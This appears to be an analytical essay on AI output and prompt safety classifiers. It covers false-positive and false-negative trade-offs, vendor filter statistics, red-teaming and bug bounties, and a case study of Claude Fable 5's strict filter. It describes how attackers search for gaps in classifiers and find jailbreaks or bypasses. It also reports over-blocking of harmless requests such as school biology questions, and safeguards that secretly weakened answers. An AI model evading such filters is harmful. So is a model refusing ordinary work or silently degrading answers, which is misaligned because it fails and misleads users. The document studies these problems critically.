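| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for a verdict | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

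Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. If a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1, the average is $(500 - 50)/100 = 4.5$ in a prompt of 100 tokens but about −1 in one of 900,000. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most, but it still averages over the whole prompt, so the harmless tokens can still outweigh a short harmful request.

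One repair is to average over ten tokens at a time and keep the highest result, which is 10 in both prompts. But taking the maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt contains more places where a harmless passage can score high by accident. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a prompt with 900,000 windows would have a 59% chance of at least one ($1 - e^{-0.9}$). Another design that used maximums flagged 82% of valid long prompts. The version with ten-token windows combined the maximum with learned attention weights and flagged 1.2%.

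Training on long prompts worked as well, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much.

The linear probe with the running average missed only 5.4% of attacks made over several messages, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The researchers also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The developers set each probe's threshold by weighting each kind of error: 50 for flagging an ordinary prompt, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless request about security. The probe with ten-token windows, which they chose for further tests, flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short harmless security requests. They accepted this imbalance when they chose the weights, so security professionals get false positives more often than other users.

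Google's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows prompts below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. The language model can't correct false positives above the upper threshold because it never receives those prompts.

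### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cascade in which a fast classifier flags anything about biology or cybersecurity, and a language model trained to apply the safety policy then determines whether to block the response. This design is sensible because embeddings separate text most easily by topic. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers on the model's activations can also pause a response while another check determines whether it is harmful.

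OpenAI gives the share of high-risk cases that the monitoring system caught, from which the miss rates follow.

| Missed | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| Responses | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Overall | 5.2% | 19.4% |

The test cases were deliberately difficult and included borderline ones, so the filter may miss fewer harmful responses in ordinary use. "Overall" may mean that the system caught either the prompt or the response in the same conversation. If so, and if misses on the two were independent, the overall miss rates would be about 1.3% in biology and 5.1% in cybersecurity. The actual rates are about four times as high, which suggests that the same conversations are hard to classify at both points. On this reading, checking the prompt as well as the response adds almost nothing in cybersecurity.

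OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for this monitor, so its operating point is only partly public. In the card, OpenAI reports that the largest model wrongly refused 1.1% of benign biology requests in a test, but those refusals came from the model itself, before any filter was applied. OpenAI also states that the new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as earlier ones, and acknowledges that they can inconvenience benign users, who can retry a prompt on a less capable model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the additional blocked activity was legitimate.

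OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a catch rate of 97.6% for a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the company's own coding agents. That rate is based on 21 transcripts and isn't comparable with the figures for the output filter.

### Making a search expensive

Better classifiers make false negatives rarer. Developers can also make the remaining ones more expensive to find.

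Developers can try to slow attackers by hiding the classifier's verdicts and scores. In theory, hiding a linear filter's score multiplies the number of queries an attack needs by about ten. The practical evidence is indirect. OpenAI gave outside testers live feedback on classifier labels and access to the monitor's reasoning, and reports that this let them search for weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had this access and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Measuring how much the feedback helped would require a comparison with equally skilled testers who lacked it.

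Developers can also link queries from the same account. A search for false negatives produces many refusals, and ordinary use produces very few. Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted red-teaming queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. At the final system's average refusal rate of 0.05%, a person who sends 200 messages should expect 0.1 refusals, while someone above the 5% threshold would have more than ten.

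False positives are also concentrated in certain users. The 2025 chemical-weapons filter flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions, so a chemist who asked 200 such questions would get about 52 refusals and look like a determined attacker. Counting refusals therefore makes it hard to separate legitimate accounts from attackers' accounts, just as it is hard to separate safe texts from unsafe ones. It may also make the consequences worse, since the chemist could lose the account and not just an answer.

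Linking queries also requires knowing which ones come from the same person. One person can have several accounts, and a company that builds on OpenAI's models may send thousands of people's queries through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each user but doesn't require it. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and gives no error rates for it.

Without a measurement of how well rate limits work, we can only make a rough estimate. Anthropic's final test produced one serious failure in 198,000 queries. At 100 queries a day per account, sending that many would take one account over five years, or 200 accounts ten days. But most of those queries came from people who found nothing, and the successful tester reported 30 hours of work. A rate limit therefore slows an automated search much more than it slows a skilled person who thinks between attempts.

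Sanctions add a risk to every attempt. Let $s$ be the chance that a query succeeds and $b$ the chance that it gets the account banned first. If both stay constant, the chance of success before a ban is

$$\frac{s}{s+b}.$$

With $s = 1/198{,}000$ and a hypothetical $b$ of 1 in 1,000, this is about 0.5%, so an attacker would need about 200 accounts on average. How much that deters attackers depends on the price of a new account. In practice, OpenAI sends accounts that reach a risk threshold to automated and sometimes human review, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. It also offers verified researchers wider access, which should reduce the harm to legitimate users whom the system flags.

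Bug bounties pay people to report a false negative instead of using or selling it. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000 in its first programme. A bounty is unlikely to influence an attacker who values the harmful output more than the prize. The reports also give developers failures to fix, but a fix may not extend far beyond the reported case. The best attack OpenAI found with its automated search succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after fixes, but the UK AI Security Institute expects more testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

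### What red-teaming hours measure

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on Anthropic's first programme, based on usage logs and their own reports, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high. It averages about 26 hours for each of the 183 participants. The same total from a few people working for months would be a different test, because each person could build on more of their own earlier attempts. The only universal jailbreak against the single exchange classifier took its finder 100 hours.

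In 1,736 hours, nobody in the bounty programme found a way to get detailed answers to all eight questions from Anthropic's final system. If such discoveries occur at a steady rate, then at the 95% confidence level this result is still compatible with a rate as high as one every 580 hours. This estimate applies only to people with skills, tools and motives similar to the participants'.

No participant in the bounty programme for the cascade of two exchange classifiers found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. The company then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

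The payment rules also affect what testers look for. In the first programme, testers earned the reward once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so they had little reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful reports mostly exploited the scoring system, and that the grading overrated the usefulness of many answers.

Developers can reasonably reply that an attacker often needs more than one false negative. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise may need reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. They calculate that the filter reduces the help an attacker gets with a 50-step process by five orders of magnitude. They offer this only as an illustration,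 and it assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because one method then works at nearly every step, so the calculation depends on evidence that attackers can't find one.

Red-teaming also tests the software around the classifier. In Anthropic's first programme, an error in the software that delivered the responses led to one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, even though the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text.

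## Claude Fable 5: a strict filter in public use

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that it knew would block many harmless requests. It also gave a small group of vetted organisations the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. In its launch post, Anthropic said that such a model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks or design dangerous viruses. The company chose to release the model with a filter that was too broad rather than wait for a more precise one.

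When the filter flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It makes a false positive less harmful, because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. A developer who sets the threshold by weighing the harm of each error, as Sameni suggests, can therefore justify a lower one.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The final system tested by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of exchanges, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can include many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges and fallbacks were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, or about five times the rate for the system Cunningham and colleagues tested.

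The launch tests found few false negatives in cybersecurity. When nobody tried to evade the filter, Fable made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. One outside tester sent Fable harmful requests in single messages, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. A bug bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test.

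### What the filter reads

Fable's classifiers screen requests as well as outputs, so this case is partly about prompt filtering. Either the user's request or what the model has begun to write can trigger a fallback, and Anthropic's 5% figure doesn't separate the two.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes the design most clearly. For cybersecurity, a probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the filter blocks the exchange. Anthropic developed this kind of cascade in its work on Constitutional Classifiers.

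Both stages therefore depend on embeddings. The June version probably worked similarly, since the launch post describes its classifiers as an extension of earlier ones. Anthropic has said less about the biology filter, which it describes as a smaller AI system trained on data generated from a written list of rules.

The training data for the Fable 5.1 cyber classifiers started with harmful exchanges. Anthropic then added versions of these that imitated the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, along with attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

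### The safety margin

The diagrams in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) arrange cybersecurity requests from benign through ambiguous to harmful. Finding security flaws is ambiguous, because both attackers and defenders do it, while building a chain of exploits is clearly harmful. Anthropic set the blocking threshold inside the benign region, so the filter also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The blocked part of the benign region is called the safety margin, and the diagrams show a much wider one for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

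In July, Anthropic published a more detailed version of the policy with four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
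| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches, education | Allow |

The main difficulty, which the diagrams leave out, is that the filter orders requests by score, while the diagrams order them by how harmful they are. If the two orders were the same, Anthropic could put the boundary where ambiguous requests begin, without a margin. The margin is useful because some harmful requests score lower than some benign ones, and a lower threshold catches some of them. A harmful request that the classifier scores like an ordinary programming question gets through even with a wide margin.

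The margin also gives some protection against evasion, because it puts harmful requests that the filter already blocked further from the boundary. Anthropic's diagrams distinguish three types of jailbreak by their results. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests in the margin or the ambiguous region, a narrow harmful jailbreak gets a specific kind of harmful answer, and a universal jailbreak gets a whole class of harmful answers.

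Anthropic made the margin for biology and chemistry so wide that most requests about them would fall back to Opus 4.8, according to its launch post. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of topics related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough against well-resourced attackers.

### A test with 120 exam questions

In June, a pseudonymous tester measured how this policy affected ordinary questions. The test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a general exam benchmark. The tester sent each question separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked for only the letter of the right answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions.

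| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5's filter |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 43 of 120 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to restore their energy supply after hard exercise. The expected answer was a single letter, which gave a classifier almost nothing to classify, so the filter must have reacted mainly to the questions.

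The tester emphasised that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, and concluded that it didn't distinguish ordinary teaching from research. The samples are too small to establish that the block rates differ. If the filter blocked both subjects at the same rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.10$). The gap between school biology and college medicine is harder to attribute to chance ($p \approx 0.006$), but it is one of many comparisons a reader could pick out after seeing the results.

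The second conclusion is more plausible, but it describes what Anthropic had already announced. A filter meant to send nearly all biology to another model should flag a question about giraffes, so the blocks were not a misfire, as the tester called them. It is more surprising that four virology questions passed. This may be because some virology exam questions are mainly about public health.

The 36% total depends on the choice of subjects. In the four subjects from the life sciences and chemistry, the filter blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. In mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, it blocked none of 45, although a filter that blocks 6% of such questions would also pass all 45 about one time in twenty. The result for computer security fits the policy Anthropic later published, which lists education as benign, but it doesn't show how the filter treated practical security work.

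The test also shows only how the filter behaved when the test was run. Anthropic can change the filter on its servers at any time without changing the model, and on 11 June it said it was already adjusting the biology and cyber classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests.

A block rate of 72% in some subjects is compatible with an average below 5% of sessions, because most people use Fable for something else. Suppose 4% of sessions include a question about biology, chemistry or medicine and the filter triggers in 90% of these, while it triggers in 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate is then

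$$0.04 \times 0.90 + 0.96 \times 0.01 = 4.6\%.$$

Other reports also suggest that the blocks were concentrated among certain tasks and users. Some independent evaluators couldn't fully test Fable 5, and according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, its fallback rate reached 100% on ProgramBench, a software benchmark. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that Fable switched to Opus on the first message of essentially every session on his account, even when that message was just "hello!". The greeting can't have caused the switch, so the classifier was probably reacting to something else in its input, but the report doesn't establish what.

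In the exam test, Claude Code returned an error about a suspected policy violation and gave no answer from Opus. The tester pointed out that one such error could stop a longer automated job. For people running these jobs, an error from a false positive was much worse than a slightly weaker answer.

### Hidden safeguards become visible

Fable also had safeguards on a fourth subject, the development of the most advanced language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company worried about speeding up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards. The safeguards covered narrow tasks, such as building the systems that train a large model across many computers.

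At launch, these safeguards were hidden. According to the card's original wording, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Fable would keep answering in these cases rather than fall back to another model. Anthropic would make those answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's activations. Anthropic said these measures would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

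Many developers objected, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days. It announced on 11 June, in a post from its ClaudeDevs account on X, that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The claim that visible safeguards lead to more false positives comes from this post. Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", while it could target hidden ones more narrowly, so it expected more false positives until the classifiers improved. The changelog of the June system card links to the post. Willison quoted the first half of the post the same day, but the prediction of more false positives is in the second half.

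This reasoning fits the theory of boundary search, whose query counts depend on the attacker getting a clear verdict for each query. A fallback notice provides that verdict. Without the notice, an attacker has to guess from the quality of an answer whether the filter reacted, which is slow and unreliable, so the developer can keep the boundary close to the content it wants to block and catch few valid requests. Visible verdicts let an attacker find the nearest gap, which gives the developer a reason to move the boundary outwards.

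Anthropic gave no measurements for the claim, so the size of the effect is unknown. It presented the extra false positives as temporary, which makes sense because a classifier that better separates the two kinds of request could be both visible and precise. By the same reasoning, visibility also caused some of the false positives in biology and cybersecurity, since those safeguards had been visible from the start.

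A false-positive rate doesn't capture all the harm hidden safeguards can do. People who don't know an answer was deliberately weakened may rely on it, and they can't report the mistake. Outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's statement that the hidden version had very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that false positives were likely to be common, because the border between developing frontier models and other AI research, including safety research, is blurry. With visible fallbacks, users can report errors, and Anthropic can use the reports to retrain the classifier.

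### The suspension and the patch

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

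The government and Anthropic seem to have judged the severity of the bypass very differently. The government treated it as a national security matter serious enough to restrict a product used around the world. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have had reasons they didn't share with the company.

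Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It reported that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. In Anthropic's diagrams, the answers obtained through the bypass fall only within the safety margin. Anthropic also argued that if regulators recalled models over bypasses this narrow, developers could hardly release new ones.

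Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing Fable with other models is the right way to test how much harm its answers could do, because an attacker gains little from Fable if a freely available model gives the same help. But a bypass also shows that someone could get past the filter, and one harmless result doesn't establish what else the same approach could get through. The better evidence on that point is that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

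By the end of June, Anthropic and the US government were closer to agreement. Anthropic reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is consistent with the government's earlier concern if officials thought the model was so dangerous that even a small gap in a strong filter was unacceptable.

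The dispute led Anthropic to propose a common scale for jailbreak severity. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Quartz, 2026). The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

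On this scale, the same bypass can change level over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The scale therefore measures the harm that a false negative can do, which a filter's false-negative rate does not measure.

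Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would catch other techniques.

The patch also made the filter flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is expected because harmful and harmless requests overlap. Someone looking for a flaw to exploit and someone fixing a bug read the same code and ask similar questions about it, so a classifier trained to block the first will tend to block some of the second. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. It described the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work, so the patch added little direct protection to offset the extra false alarms.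 The patch may have helped more by getting the model back into use.

### Fewer false positives in August and September

Two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote its classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

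Students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions benefited most. Anthropic mentions help with interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

Anthropic didn't publish a false-negative rate for the new classifier. It said only that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show the false-negative rate, because harmful requests are so rare that they hardly affect the number of fallbacks. Suppose the launch filter blocked 1,000 biology requests, including two from people seeking help with a weapon. After an 85% cut, it would block 150. If one of the two dangerous requests were among the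 850 that now pass, the false-negative rate would have risen from zero to 50%.

The launch filter blocked almost all biology, so it can't have missed much harmful content, at least when nobody was trying to evade it. Any narrower filter could miss more. Anthropic may have kept the increase in misses very small, but nobody outside the company can tell without a published miss rate.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with changes to the cyber filter. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reported that Anthropic claimed a 60% reduction in false positives. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the filter produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but is still more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5.

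Part of the reduction comes from a looser policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code for any user, as Opus 5 already was. Many of these requests fell within Fable 5's safety margin and were blocked, but now pass. The change should also help people who are only debugging, because their requests resemble searches for security flaws, which the filter no longer has to block.

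At the same time, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor. A wider margin normally blocks more requests, so if the 60% counts every harmless request that the filter blocked, the other changes must have more than offset that increase.

### Better classifier, moved threshold or new definition

A developer can report fewer false positives because the classifier separates safe and unsafe requests better, because the threshold is higher, or because the definition of an error has changed. The two-curve model shows how different these explanations are. In that model, a filter on a sensitive subject with an AUC of 0.95 that misses 1% of unsafe requests blocks 50% of valid ones. Suppose the developer then announces 85% fewer false positives, so the share of valid requests blocked falls from 50% to 7.5%.

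| What changed | Reported false positives | Valid requests actually blocked | Unsafe requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Higher threshold | 7.5% | 7.5% | 19% |
| Better classifier, with an AUC of 0.996 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 1% |
| Most blocks in the safety margin no longer count as errors | 7.5% | 50% | 1% |

The announcement is the same in the last three rows. With a higher threshold, the filter misses 19 times as many unsafe requests as before. A better classifier helps users without helping attackers. In the last row, only the count has changed.

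Loosening the policy also changes a definition, but unlike the change in the last row, it changes the filter's verdicts. If a developer decides that a kind of request is now acceptable, the filter can let it through without this counting as a false negative. Whether this makes the world less safe depends on which policy, the old or the new, was right about that request.

The August update probably combined a better classifier with a moved boundary. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, and Anthropic writes that the classifier got better at telling benign requests from those with a possible harmful use. Both changes are plausible. The launch filter had to recognise little more than the subject of a request, the distinction embeddings make most easily, so new training data could teach it a good deal. Anthropic's view of what is harmful stayed the same, since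 it had never considered school biology dangerous, but it became less willing to block harmless content.

The definition matters more for September, because Anthropic has used "false positive" in two senses. The August post counts harmless requests in the safety margin as false positives. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", but the margin is intended to block harmless requests. If the 60% follows the second definition, it may leave out many harmless requests that the filter still blocks. It is unclear from the published figures which definition applies.

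To separate these effects, Anthropic could run the old and new filters on the same requests, with the same labels, and publish both error rates. The set would need many harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. Otherwise, a filter could again do well by recognising the topic.

Some of the remaining blocks would persist even with a much better classifier, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. Anthropic accepts in its July post that the difference is who is asking and with what authorization. It therefore relaxes the safeguards for people whose work it has verified, through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but keeps the filter for everyone else. The next version also sends flagged requests to older models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.
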